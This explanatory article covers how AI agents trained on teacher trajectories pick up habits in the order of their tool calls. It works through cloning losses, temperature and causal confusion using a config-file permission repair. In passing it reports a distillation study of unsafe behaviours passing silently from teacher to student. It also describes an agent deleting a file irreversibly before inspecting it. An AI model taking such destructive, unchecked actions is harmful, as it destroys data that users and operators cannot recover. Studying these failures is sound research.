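# How AI agents learn the order of tool calls from demonstrations

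## What is a sequencing habit in an AI agent?

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it take actions such as reading files, running commands, and changing records in a database. Most tasks require several actions, and most allow some freedom in their order. A sequencing habit is a tendency to take certain actions in a certain order when the task allows others. For example, one agent reads a file before editing it, while another edits immediately and reads the file only if something breaks. Both often finish the task, so the difference is easy to miss.

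Developers commonly train a new agent on recorded runs of an older one. Those recordings include the order in which the older agent does its work, whether or not anyone meant to teach that order.

### The agent loop and its record

On its own, a language model takes in text, puts out text and stops. Hugging Face's glossary *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) describes an agent, in the usual shorthand, as a model plus a harness. The harness is the software that gives the model tools, runs the actions it requests and returns the results. Each of these actions is called a tool call.

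Bolin (2026) describes the cycle for Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*. The harness first assembles a prompt from instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model then returns either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as running `ls` to list a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model returns a final message. A single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

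The model produces each tool call with the results of earlier calls in its prompt, so reading a file can affect only the calls that follow, and reading it early can affect more of them.

A trajectory is the complete record of an agent's attempt at a task. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* also calls this a "transcript" or "trace". *Understanding Software Engineering Agents* (Bouzenia and Pradel, 2025) defines a trajectory more precisely as a sequence of triples (t₁, a₁, r₁), (t₂, a₂, r₂), ..., where t is the model's written reasoning, a is the action and r is the result. The paper's sample of 120 trajectories from three code-repairing agents contained 2,822 steps, or about 24 per trajectory, which is long enough for patterns in the order of actions to appear.

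A sequencing habit concerns only the order of calls inside a trajectory, which is easy to confuse with two other orders. One is the order in which the harness lists tools in the prompt, which can affect which tool a model picks. Bolin reports that a Codex bug once shuffled part of this list between queries, which wasted computation because the servers could no longer reuse earlier work. The other is the order of the training examples, which a developer can shuffle without changing the order of calls inside any trajectory.

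### Teachers and students

Distillation is training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), leading AI companies routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions. For agents, the outputs are trajectories. *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (Hu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift in 2023 and 2024 in how developers got models to use tools. Before then, they mostly wrote careful prompts for a fixed model. Afterwards, they increasingly trained the skill into the model, often on examples from a stronger model.

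In *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?*, Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026) had four teacher models do the same computing tasks, each task in its own isolated container, all through a harness called Terminus-2. At every turn, the teacher wrote an analysis, a plan and some shell commands. The harness ran the commands in a terminal and returned the screen output. The researchers then trained student models on 8,100 successful runs from each teacher. *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) uses the same harness with a newer teacher, Qwen3.8-Max, and allows each run up to 100 turns and one hour.

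### Fifteen ways to repair a configuration file

Suppose a billing service fails to start because it cannot read its configuration file. A careless update gave the file to the wrong account and switched off all its read permissions. The agent works as root, the Linux administrator account, and may make five calls:

- `stat`, which shows the file's owner, its permissions and what kind of file it is
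- a lookup of the account under which the service runs
- `chown`, which gives the file to that account
- `chmod`, which lets the file's owner read it
- a restart of the service

The first two are inspection calls, which only read the environment. The other three are state-changing calls, which alter it.

Some of the order is fixed. The agent has to look up the account's name before it can run `chown`. It has to run both `chown` and `chmod` before the restart, because the service reads the file as it starts and would otherwise fail again. `stat` can run at any point. These constraints form a partial order, which ranks some pairs of calls and leaves the others unranked.

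Five calls can be ordered in 120 ways, and 15 of those orders are consistent with the three arrows. `chmod` comes before `chown` in ten of the 15, simply because `chown` must come after the lookup. Only five of the 15 put `stat` before both repairs.

Agent builders use the same kind of graph. *PowerDAG* (2026), a system for analysing electricity grids, lets two calls run in either order when no chain of arrows connects them. It also gives each repeated call its own point in the graph, so a `stat` before the repair and a `stat` after it would be separate points. *AgentSkiller* (2026), which generates practice tasks for agents, sorts the arrows by the reason for the order. Some reflect the state of the system, as when a user has to log in before doing anything sensitive. Others carry data, as when one call needs a customer number that another returns. The rest reflect custom, such as viewing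 an item before adding it to a cart.

Customary orderings are common. *ParaAgent* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used language models to judge the relations among 50,011 tools. The models marked 43,087 orderings as required and 104,416, about 71% of the total, as non-mandatory. These are models' judgments about tools in general, and the ratio could be different for any particular job. Still, an agent that follows only the required orderings has to choose much of the order itself.

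Even the dependency of `chown` on the lookup is not strict, because the model can guess the account name. Service accounts often share the name of the service, so a guess of `billing` may well be right. If no such account exists, the command fails harmlessly, but if the name belongs to some other account, the file goes to the wrong owner a second time.

### Calls that are almost interchangeable

Interchangeable calls give the same final result in either order. For the billing file, `chown` and `chmod` are interchangeable because either order leaves the right account owning a file that it can read. But if `chmod` goes first, the wrong account can briefly read the file, which matters if it contains passwords.

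For other files, the order also changes the final result. Linux can mark a program with a set-user-ID bit, which makes it run with its owner's powers, whoever starts it. According to the Linux manual page *chown(2)*, changing the owner of an executable file clears this bit, and since version 2.2.13 this happens even when root makes the change. The POSIX standard, in *chown(3p)*, requires this only for processes without special privileges. On Linux, the bit therefore survives only if the agent runs `chown` before setting it with `chmod`. Whether the order of two tool calls matters depends on the file and on what the agent is trying to set, so it can't be determined from the tools' names alone.

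No arrow forces `stat` to come first, but its value depends heavily on when it runs. If the configuration file is a symbolic link (a pointer to a file elsewhere), `chown` follows the link and changes the owner of the real file, which another service may be using. Running `stat` beforehand shows the link and records the old owner and permissions, which the agent would need to restore them.

A graph of hard dependencies does not capture this. Yue and colleagues built an agent that sends out calls in layers, each containing every call whose prerequisites are complete. If the graph had only the three arrows, the first layer for the billing service would contain `stat`, the lookup and `chmod`. The agent would then make the change at the same time as the inspection that should inform it.

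### When an order counts as a habit

An order of tool calls should be called a habit only if there is evidence that it recurs and that the agent could have used a different one. A single run can't show either. Anthropic recommends running several trials of each task because agents behave differently from run to run, and studying the order of their calls requires repeated trials for the same reason.

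If the lookup precedes `chown` in all 50 successful repairs of the billing service, that isn't evidence of a habit, because the task requires that order. If `chmod` precedes `chown` in 48 of them, a habit may be the reason. The usual measure is the precedence rate, which is the share of trajectories containing both calls in which a given one comes first. Here it is 96% for `chmod`. An agent choosing at random among the 15 valid orders would already put `chmod` first two times in three, so 50% is the wrong baseline. A better one is the same model's rate in the same harness before the training in question. The harness must stay the same because, as Hugging Face points out, the same model can behave very differently with other prompts or tools. A single instruction to check files before changing them could produce a very regular order without any training.

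Showing that the agent had a choice can be harder than counting. In *When Agents Look the Same*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) do this by comparing different models on the same task. They count a tool as mandatory if every successful model uses it and as optional if only some do. To cancel a flight, for example, every agent has to call the cancellation tool, but only some fetch the booking details first. By this rule, one successful repair without `stat` makes `stat` optional. However, a habit common to every model in the comparison would look like a requirement. The researchers also measure how often an agent queries before it writes and how often it reads afterwards to check.

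The final state of the system doesn't show whether an agent has a sequencing habit either, so anyone studying order has to read the trajectories. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether agents know when not to act, counts a task as complete if the agent made the critical calls in any order. That is reasonable for its purpose, but an agent that makes changes before checking the system passes just as easily as one that checks first.

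A disposition is a sequencing habit, or a preference for a certain first action, that persists on tasks unlike those in the training data. Suppose a student learned from hundreds of file repairs in which the teacher changed permissions before looking at them. The student has a habit if it does the same with a new configuration file, and it shows evidence of a disposition if it also rewrites a database's access rules before reading the current ones. How different the new tasks must be is a matter of judgement, but carrying the habit over from files to databases is much stronger evidence than carrying it over from files to folders.

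Students may acquire such tendencies by copying an order that is visible in their demonstrations, or they may pick up a preference for a certain first action from demonstrations that never show that action. These two claims need different evidence. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (Dang, Xie and Younis, 2026) tests the second. One of its test tasks, in which a web application's configuration file has "incorrect access settings", closely resembles the billing example. The study records which permission-changing command the agent issues first and ignores `ls`, `cat` and `stat`, so an agent that inspects the file carefully and then runs `chmod` counts as `chmod`-first. Its measure is a first-action rate, the share of tasks on which the first scored action belongs to a given class. This rate doesn't show whether the agent inspected anything before it acted.

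### Inspection before deletion

Dang and colleagues also study deletion, which worries them because it is irreversible, working agents commonly have permission to do it, and few tasks require it. In the billing example, an agent could skip the repair, delete the configuration file and restart the service, guessing that the file is corrupt and that the service will write a new one. If the agent runs `stat` first, it sees that the file has the wrong owner and has no reason to delete anything. Running `stat` after the deletion shows only that the file is missing. Even if the agent then has good evidence that its guess was wrong, it can't recover the settings unless somebody kept a backup.

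The opposite mistake does little harm. An agent that starts by inspecting the wrong file wastes a call, but it can correct the mistake with the next one. Changes to ownership or permissions fall in between, since the agent can usually reverse them if it noted the old values first.

An agent does not always need to inspect something before acting on it. If it made a temporary file two steps ago, it learns little by examining the file before deleting it, so a teacher can sensibly skip that check. The danger is that a student learns to skip the check on temporary files and then also skips it on a file that nobody can rebuild.

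## How does imitation training store an order of actions?

Imitation training stores an order of actions as the probability of each possible next call, given the trajectory so far. The student learns to predict what the teacher wrote next, and predicting this well includes predicting the order of the teacher's calls. The recordings don't label an order as required or merely preferred.

### The loss and the mask

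Researchers call this kind of training behavioural cloning. It trains a model to predict a demonstrator's next action from what came before, much as a language model learns to predict the next word. The training software splits a trajectory into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the student gives each token a probability based on all the tokens before it. Training then reduces a number called the loss:

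L(θ) = − Σᵢ mᵢ · log p_θ(yᵢ | y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

Here yᵢ is the i-th token and p_θ is the probability that a student with weights θ assigns. The mask mᵢ is 1 for tokens that the teacher wrote and 0 for all others, including the user's request and tool outputs. A teacher token adds nothing to the loss if the student assigns it a probability of 1, and its contribution grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

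In *Distilling LLM Agent into Small Models with Retrieval and Code Tools*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2025) write the same loss step by step. The loss covers each step's thought and action, given the task and all earlier steps, but excludes the observation (the tool's output). In the billing example, the account name that the lookup returns stays in the student's context, so the student learns to run `chown` with that name but is not trained to produce the lookup's output.

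*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to post-training, explains that developers leave tool output out of the loss because a model that learns to predict it may start inventing results instead of calling the tool. The loss keeps falling smoothly while this happens, so the developer gets no warning.

Including tool output in the loss may also help. In *Don't Mask the Environment*, Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026) trained models on 50,000 terminal trajectories, both with the usual mask, which excludes tool output from the loss, and without it. Tool output made up about 45% of the tokens. After imitation training, their smaller model solved about the same share of tasks on a single attempt either way (4.5% with the mask and 4.4% without it). After further training with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful runs, the figures were 5.6% and 7.2%. The larger model did better with the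 mask on single attempts, but worse with it when given 16 attempts.

Training with the usual mask left the student worse than the original model at predicting what a command would print. A student can therefore get better at producing the teacher's next command while getting worse at predicting what commands do. Zhang and colleagues did not measure the order of calls, but a student would need to know what two calls do to work out for itself whether it could swap them.

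### Why an equally good order costs more

By the chain rule of probability, the probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its items, each given the items before it. *From Actions to Understanding* (Kaur, Padhi and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule to factor a trajectory's probability into one conditional probability per action. Taking logarithms turns the product into the sum that appears in the loss.

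Suppose the teacher in the billing example has run `stat` and looked up the service's account. It then runs `chown`, `chmod` and the restart. If h stands for the history up to that point, the probability of the two repairs in the teacher's order is:

p(`chown`, `chmod` | h) = p(`chown` | h) × p(`chmod` | h, `chown`)

Students that always make both repairs can still differ in which they make first. On this demonstration, using natural logarithms, a student that would start with `chown` 90% of the time has a loss of 0.11, one that is evenly split has a loss of 0.69, and one that would start with `chmod` 90% of the time has a loss of 2.30, about 20 times the first student's. All of them repair the service every time. Training raises the probability of `chown` at this point and, since the probabilities must add up to one, lowers that of `chmod`. The loss has no term for the final state of the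 file, so nothing offsets this change.

A loss that ignored order would add the probabilities of both sequences before taking the logarithm. Madaan, Rajagopal and colleagues (2022), in *Conditional set generation using Seq2seq models*, give this sum for tasks in which the right answer is a set, such as the emotions expressed in a paragraph. Under it, every student in the example would have a loss of zero, because the two orders together have a probability of 1. But the number of orders grows so fast with the size of the set that computing the full sum soon becomes impractical. Ordinary cloning counts only the order in the recording. Madaan and colleagues point out that if one item always comes before another in the data, the trained model gives the reverse sequence a probability close to zero.

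The loss from order can be larger over a whole trajectory. The billing repair has 15 valid orders, and a student that spreads its probability evenly over them has a loss of log 15, or about 2.71, from order alone. If the teacher always uses the same order, the student can eliminate this loss by learning it. If the teacher uses all 15 equally often, no student can average below 2.71, and favouring one order raises the average. Training therefore pushes the student harder to learn an order when the demonstrations are more regular, whether or not the regularity is useful.

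Much of the loss for predicting the order may fall on text that comes before the command. If the teacher writes "First I'll fix the owner", the next command is almost certain to be `chown`, so the student has to predict the order when it predicts that sentence. This matters for training schemes that give some tokens more weight. *AgentTune* (2026), a training system for agents that use tools, doubles the weight of tool calls because a malformed call is a more serious failure than imprecise prose. If the earlier text already makes the call predictable, there is little loss at the call to double, so the extra weight does little to teach the order.

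Kang and colleagues found that these opening thoughts depended on how they prompted the teacher. When they asked it to reason step by step, it tended to begin by setting out what it needed to identify. When they ran it as an agent, it tended to state a calculation and go straight to it. They used a special prompt to make the teacher start its agent runs in the planning style, then trained students on those runs. The students did not need the prompt when they ran.

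### What an 80% majority becomes

Real teachers are rarely perfectly consistent. Suppose that in 100 demonstrations with equivalent histories, the teacher runs `chown` first in 80 and `chmod` first in 20. If q is the student's probability of starting with `chown`, its average loss at this point is:

−0.8 log q − 0.2 log(1 − q)

The loss is lowest where 0.8/q equals 0.2/(1 − q), which gives q = 0.8. The best-fitting student therefore starts with `chown` 80% of the time, as often as its teachers do. Its loss is 0.50, compared with 0.69 for a student that starts with `chown` 50% of the time and 0.62 for one that does so 94% of the time. A student that always started with `chown` would have an infinite loss, because it would give zero probability to 20 of the demonstrations.

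The student may still behave differently when it runs, because developers often adjust its probabilities before sampling from them. They usually do this with a setting called the temperature, T, which raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. A temperature of 0.5 squares each probability, so 0.8 becomes 0.64 and 0.2 becomes 0.04. After rescaling, the share of `chown` is 0.64/0.68, or about 94%. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely option, raises it to 100%.

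| Share of demonstrations with `chown` first | Student at temperature 1 | Student at temperature 0.5 | Greedy student |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 100% |
| 80% | 80% | 94% | 100% |
| 95% | 95% | 99.7% | 100% |

These settings are realistic. Kang and colleagues used greedy decoding for their distilled agents, except with a method that samples several candidate actions and picks among them. Zhang and colleagues ran a model at temperature 0.6, which would raise an 80% probability to about 91%. An agent can therefore vary its order of actions much less than its teacher, even if training copied the teacher's split exactly.

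The arithmetic applies when a single token decides the order, but the result can reverse otherwise. Suppose the teacher announces `chown` first in 80% of runs, using ten wordings that each start with a different token and each appear in 8% of runs. In the other 20%, it announces `chmod` first, always with the same wording. The most likely first token then leads to `chmod`, so a greedy student starts with `chmod` every time. At a temperature of 0.5, the student starts with `chown` in about 62% of runs. Lowering the temperature favours the most common wording, even when that wording leads to the less common order.

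The 80% figure also holds only if nothing in the history shows which order the teacher will choose. If the teacher avoids running `chmod` first whenever the request mentions passwords, a student that detects this pattern can predict the teacher better than one that always outputs 80%.

### When the minority order disappears before training

In the 80% example, the student's training data still includes the minority order. A method from machine translation can remove that order before training starts.

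Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, wanted small translation models (students) that performed like large ones (teachers). The existing approach, which they call word-level distillation, trains the student to match the teacher's probabilities for each next word. They proposed matching the teacher's distribution over whole sentences instead. There are far too many possible sentences to sum over, so they replaced the distribution with its single most likely sentence. In practice, they ran the teacher over the training set with beam search, which keeps several promising partial translations at once and returns the best complete one. They then trained the student on those outputs as if they were ordinary translations.

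With greedy decoding, a small English-to-German model trained in the normal way scored 14.7 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. The same model scored 18.9 when trained on the teacher's outputs. This training also made the model's probability much more concentrated. Its greedy translation held 16.9% of the total on average, compared with 0.9% for the normally trained model and 1.3% for the teacher. Kim and Rush suggest that the small model did better because it no longer used capacity to model the whole range of possible translations.

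If a developer applied this to the billing example, the minority order could vanish. A teacher that starts with `chown` 80% of the time on every task would, if its likeliest complete run has `chown` first, produce a dataset in which `chown` always comes first. The best-fitting student then starts with `chown` 100% of the time even at a temperature of 1. Raising the temperature wouldn't bring back the other order, because the student gives it no probability to raise. (A real student would probably keep a little from its earlier training.)

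Later translation research shows how much variety this can remove. In an example from *Non-Autoregressive Neural Machine Translation* (2017), the teacher model translates "Thank you." into the same German phrase every time, although German has several. In *Understanding Knowledge Distillation in Non-autoregressive Machine Translation*, Zhou, Gu and Neubig (2019) measured the remaining uncertainty about how a teacher would translate each word. It was 3.62 with sampling, 1.96 with greedy decoding and 1.90 with beam search.

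Zhou and colleagues also found that the teacher's German translations kept closer to the English word order than human translations did, and that weaker teachers' translations kept closer still. So distillation changed which word orders appeared in the data as well as reducing their variety. This evidence is about words in sentences, and tool calls in a trajectory could behave differently.

Agent developers usually train on whole teacher outputs too, but those outputs may not be the most likely ones. Kang and colleagues sampled one trajectory per question and discarded those with wrong answers. Sampling at a temperature of 1 preserves the teacher's split on average, so 1,000 tasks would give about 800 trajectories with `chown` first. At a temperature of 0.5, about 940 would have `chown` first. If the developer then also ran the student at 0.5, the student would start with `chown` 99.6% of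 the time.

Checking that demonstrations succeed does not even out how often each order of two interchangeable calls appears. In *Davinci-Tool*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a dataset of 30,395 demonstrations and used executable checks to confirm the outcomes. Some of their tasks also require operations in a certain order. Checks like these can reject a trajectory that breaks a necessary order, but they accept interchangeable calls in either order, so the dataset keeps whatever split the teacher produced.

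### Matching the teacher's probabilities

Word-level distillation teaches the student how likely the minority order is. The student learns that the teacher gave `chown` a probability of 0.8 and `chmod` 0.2, not just that the teacher wrote `chown`. A single demonstration is enough to convey this split, even though it shows only one of the two orders. However, the developer needs the teacher's probabilities, and a saved trajectory normally contains only text.

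Even then, the student learns that `chmod` was a possible first repair, but if the recording continues with `chown`, it doesn't show what the teacher would have done after `chmod`. To teach that, the developer would have to collect some runs in which the teacher ran `chmod` first.

Some current agent distillation separates the kinds of text in a trajectory. Liu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Agent Distillation for Large Language Model Agents*, divide it into reasoning, actions and observations. They compare the student's probabilities with the teacher's separately for reasoning and for actions, and leave observations out:

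L = λ_r · L_reasoning + λ_a · L_action

They set both weights, λ_r and λ_a, to 1. They argue for separate losses because reasoning tokens are common and action tokens are rare but decisive, so a single loss over all tokens can favour the reasoning at the expense of the actions.

Neither this separation nor the double weight in *AgentTune* makes interchangeable orders count as equal. If the teacher's probabilities at a branch are 0.8 and 0.2, the loss there is lowest when the student's probabilities are the same, and doubling that loss doesn't change this. The weights matter when the student is too small to fit everything. A heavier weight on actions would then probably make it copy the teacher's choice of calls more closely, including any arbitrary order among them.

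### Imposing an order on a set

Older research on sequence models suggests that showing the student every order has a drawback, even when the orders are equally good.

In *Order Matters*, Vinyals, Bengio and Kudlur (2015) tested LSTMs, a kind of network that was standard before today's language models, on tasks whose answers have no natural order. By the chain rule, a model can in principle compute the joint probability of a set of items in any order, but in practice the order made a large difference. A model that wrote out a sentence's grammatical structure one branch at a time scored 89.5 on a standard accuracy measure, compared with 81.5 for one that wrote it level by level. On five-word sequences, scrambling the order raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 225 to 280.

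Mixing orders caused a different problem. A set of n items has n! orders, and if the training data use them all at random, even a perfectly trained model has to divide its probability equally among them. When Vinyals and colleagues trained a model to sort numbers this way, it learned much more slowly, and with as few as five numbers it never performed as well as one trained on a fixed order. In earlier work on problems such as planning a tour of several cities, choosing one convention for the output had improved accuracy by five percentage points or more.

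This gives developers a reason to prefer consistent demonstrations. A teacher that always inspects, then edits, then tests is easier to copy than one that varies the order, even if the variation is harmless. So an agent's habit of following one order can be a side effect of tidying the data to make learning easier.

Order did not always affect learning. In one experiment, Vinyals and colleagues used groups of variables that all depended on a single "head" variable. Putting the head first usually made learning easier, but with 20,000 training examples, or when the variables were almost deterministic, the model learned equally well with the head last. An awkward order may therefore matter less when there is more data.

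They also tried using the model's own probabilities to select the order. When training reinforced whichever order was currently most probable, the model got stuck on a random one that depended on its initial weights. They fixed this by first training on all orders equally for 1,000 steps and then sampling orders in proportion to their probability. Ordinary cloning doesn't have this particular problem, since the demonstrations supply the order, but the experiment shows that a strong preference for an order can arise even when the task gives no reason for it.

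Madaan and colleagues found a compromise between training on one order and training on every order. They estimated which labels in a set depended on each other, fixed the order of those pairs and varied the order of the rest. They also put the size of the set at the start of the output. Together, these changes produced an average relative improvement of about 20% across four datasets. A developer could use the billing repair's dependency graph to decide which calls to keep in order and which to shuffle. *SimpleTool* (2026) similarly shuffles the earlier calls in its training examples when calls can run in parallel.

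More recent work has trained neural networks to predict text in arbitrary orders. In *Any-Order GPT as Masked Diffusion Model*, Xue, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained two networks of the same size. The one that had to handle every order learned much more slowly than the one that read from left to right, although a perfect model would reach the same loss in any order. A single fixed random order was also slower than left to right, so variety alone does not explain the difference. Mixing in 10% of left-to-right examples helped the any-order model even when it was tested on other orders. *Train for the Worst, Plan for the Best* (2025) likewise found that models trained on random orders of text made poorer use of extra computation.

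In *OrderGPT*, Yang, Lyu and Hu (2026) prove that the gap can be permanent. They construct a model of limited capacity and data in which each variable depends on its neighbour in a chain. The model can represent the data exactly if it follows the chain, but if it must handle random orders, its average loss stays higher by a fixed amount, even with unlimited data. They also built a system that learns an order during training. On ordinary text, it recovered almost exactly the left-to-right order without being given that order.

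These results apply to agents only by analogy. An any-order model varies only the order in which it predicts tokens, and each token keeps its place in the finished text. It could predict the restart before the `chown` and still produce a trajectory in which `chown` comes first. When an agent swaps two calls, the trajectory itself changes. The studies support the idea that regular sequences are easier for a limited model to learn, but they don't show how much a language model loses by learning two orders of `chown` and `chmod`. The loss could be small, since there are only two orders and thousands of examples.

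### Histories that the teacher never produced

The loss measures the student's predictions only at histories that appear in the demonstrations, so its predictions at any other history add nothing to the loss.

Suppose every teacher runs `stat` before the repairs, and `stat` always works. A student learns to run `stat` and then `chown`. If `stat` later times out, the student might retry it, or it might run `chown` anyway because `chown` usually follows `stat`. A student that retries and one that runs `chown` could have had identical losses throughout training. Which of these a student does depends on what it had learned beforehand and how it generalizes from the demonstrations, including whether it relies more on its own past calls than on their results.

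The student's own mistakes can also take it to unfamiliar histories. Kim and Rush noted that when a translation model runs, one wrong word can lead to more, because each word depends on the ones before it. Agents face the same problem over longer sequences. If a student has a 2% chance of entering an unfamiliar history at each step, it has about a 38% chance of entering at least one in 24 steps, the average length of the code-repair runs that Bouzenia and Pradel studied.

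An agent trained on demonstrations may not recover after a mistake. Kaur and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated house that had to put a roll of paper next to the toilet. It began sensibly by going to the toilet and searching the shelves, but then decided that the roll was in a drawer that did not exist, and failed. They report that agents like this often continue along a failing path once they have left a good one. More recordings of flawless runs would not necessarily help, because they don't contain the situations that follow the agent's mistakes. To get those, a developer would have to run the agent and collect the resulting histories.

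## Does the student learn the reason for an order or only the order?

The student can learn either, and a low training loss doesn't show which. Suppose that in every demonstration of the billing repair, the teacher runs `stat`, sees that the file has the wrong owner and runs `chown`. A student may learn to run `chown` when `stat` shows the wrong owner, or to run `chown` after `stat` whatever `stat` shows. The two rules lead to the same actions until `stat` shows something new, such as that the file already has the right owner.

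If `stat` shows the wrong owner in all the demonstrations, both students can reach a loss of zero at this step. If `stat` instead shows a symbolic link in 5% of them, and the teacher then examines the linked file rather than running `chown`, a student that reads the output can still reach zero. A student that ignores the output can do no better than give `chown` a probability of 95%, for an average loss of 0.20. Training therefore favours reading the output, but only by 0.20 at one step of a long trajectory. If the link appears in 1% of demonstrations, the advantage falls to 0.06.

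### The brake light and the red light

Robotics researchers met this problem before language-model agents existed. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) give the example of a neural network that learns to drive from recordings of a human driver. The camera image includes the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network learns to brake when the light is on, which matches the recordings very well. On the road, the light comes on only after the network brakes, so the network never gets the cue to start. A network trained on images without the dashboard has less information but drives better, because it has to rely on cues such as pedestrians. Treating an effect of the expert's action as its cause is called causal confusion.

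To produce causal confusion, de Haan and colleagues added the expert's previous action to the input in several simulated control tasks and Atari games. They also trained identical comparison networks with that information missing or replaced by noise. All the networks predicted the expert's actions in held-out demonstrations almost perfectly. But the networks that saw the previous action needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the comparison networks, or never did. In Pong, they predicted the expert's actions better than the comparison networks but played worse. Testing a student on held-out demonstrations therefore doesn't rule out causal confusion, because the misleading pattern holds there too.

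*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) studies a common form of the problem. For example, a recording shows a driver waiting at a red light and setting off when it turns green. An imitator that repeats the driver's previous action predicts every action in the recording correctly except one, but on the road it never sets off. Wen and colleagues call this the copycat problem. They expected it when the expert's successive actions are strongly correlated and the imitator can work out past actions from its input.

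They tested for it by training a small network to predict an agent's next action from its previous nine actions alone. In all six of their simulated robot tasks, the imitator was easier to predict than the expert. For a hopping robot, the prediction error was about an eighth as large for the imitator as for the expert. The more predictable the imitator was relative to the expert, the worse it tended to perform. Some imitators of a running robot never started moving.

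An agent that uses tools easily meets the second condition, because the harness adds every past call to the prompt. It also meets the first if its teacher works in a regular order. The result would probably look different, though. An agent that ran `stat` forever would be easy to notice, but one that always runs `chown` after `stat` looks competent whenever the file's owner is wrong. Language models also start with broad knowledge of what commands do, which the robot networks lacked, so the robotics results show that the problem is possible but not how common it is in agents.

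Robotics researchers have since developed many remedies. *GABRIL* (2025), for instance, uses a human expert's recorded gaze to direct the imitator's attention to the relevant parts of an image. Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026) review this work in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* and conclude that each form of the problem has so far needed its own fix, unless the developer can keep asking the expert what to do. They also note a rival explanation, that the problem comes from the unfamiliar situations an imitator's own errors create.

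Guo and colleagues describe a case in which more data would not help. A small network learns from a human operator how to correct the actions of a large robot model. They prove that if the small network receives the large model's action as input, training it becomes equivalent to imitating the operator from scratch, because it can cancel that action and substitute its own. They therefore withhold the action from the small network. A developer can't so easily withhold past tool calls from an agent, which needs a record of what it has already done.

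### Acting before reasoning

Language-model agents usually write some reasoning before each call, but this reasoning may not show why they make it. In *Where Do CoT Training Gains Land in LLM based Agents?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how much the written reasoning contributes to the action. They trained models on successful runs by GPT-5.4 in three environments: ALFWorld (household tasks described in text), ScienceWorld (simple science experiments) and BFCL (a test of function calling).

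At several points during training, the researchers had the model choose its next action both with and without reasoning first. To prevent reasoning, they inserted the marker that opens an action, so the model had to act immediately. They call an action chosen this way a prompt action, since the model bases it only on the prompt. If training mainly taught the model to reach better actions by reasoning, the advantage of reasoning first should have grown during training.

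On held-out examples, actions chosen with and without reasoning first both matched the teacher's more often as training went on. They also increasingly matched each other in all three environments. On unseen ALFWorld tasks, agents that reasoned first did better throughout, but their lead stayed about the same, so much of the improvement was available without reasoning.

Liu and colleagues then replaced the model's reasoning with text from another example that led to a different action. In all three environments, later versions of the model were more likely to keep the original action despite the conflicting text. Reasoning can still steer an agent. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports that in simple grid worlds, models followed reasoning transplanted from another decision when they were forced to act right after it. Liu and colleagues' result is about how the influence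 of reasoning changes during training, and they found that agents' long prompts were a likely reason for the change. While writing an action, the model placed nearly 80% of its attention on the prompt. In maths and medical questions with short prompts, agreement between the two kinds of action did not increase.

This result is consistent with students learning either the reason for an order or only the order, because the prompt in these tests includes the results of earlier calls. A student that runs `chown` without writing out any reasoning, after `stat` shows the wrong owner, may be responding to the owner or only repeating the order of calls it learned. The study separates written reasoning from the rest of the context, but it does not separate the results of earlier calls from their order.

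Zhang and colleagues' work on including tool output in the loss leaves a similar gap, because a student that has become worse at predicting the output of `stat` may still respond correctly once it sees that output. They also compared how certain the students were of each part of a command after reinforcement learning. Students trained with and without tool output in the loss were about equally certain of the first few tokens, but those trained with it were less certain of the later ones, which often hold file paths and options. Learning to predict results therefore seems to have preserved more variety in how students ran a command than in which command they chose.

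### Dropping the loss on some actions

Liu and colleagues suspected that training on the action tokens strengthened the direct route from prompt to action, so they removed the loss on those tokens in a random 30% of training examples. They still trained on the reasoning and on the marker that opens an action. With imitation training, this raised an eight-billion-parameter model's score from 0.55 to 0.63 in ALFWorld, from 0.25 to 0.27 in ScienceWorld and from 0.58 to 0.62 in BFCL.

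When the change was also applied to reinforcement learning, the same model's scores on unfamiliar kinds of task rose by 0.03 in ALFWorld, 0.04 in ScienceWorld and 0.06 in BFCL. The ScienceWorld gain from imitation training is fragile, since dropping the loss on half of the examples gave a score of 0.24, slightly below ordinary training.

After the change, further training no longer made the models more likely to keep their original action when Liu and colleagues swapped in conflicting reasoning. The advantage of reasoning first generally grew in ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, but results were mixed in BFCL, where the prompts are more structured and the model has fewer actions to choose from.

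Liu and colleagues did not measure the order of calls. In some examples, their method stops training the student directly on the teacher's next call, but it still trains the student on the reasoning, which often includes that call. So the method might improve an agent's results while leaving the order of its calls mostly unchanged.

### Shuffled steps in the training data

Another way to test what a student learns from a sequence is to scramble it before training. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) scrambled written solutions to maths problems. Their demonstrations contained reasoning steps, not tool calls, so the student received no results from outside.

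They took 4,618 correct solutions from QwQ-32B-Preview and used another model to divide the reasoning into steps. They then shuffled the steps, deleted them or replaced them with steps from other solutions. In separate versions, they kept the steps in place and corrupted their content, for example by replacing digits with random ones. They trained a copy of the student, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, on each version.

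| Training data | Average accuracy on four maths tests |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 56.7% |
| Intact solutions | 66.3% |
| One third of steps shuffled | 62.3% |
| Two thirds of steps shuffled | 57.2% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| All steps deleted, leaving only the final write-up | 49.5% |
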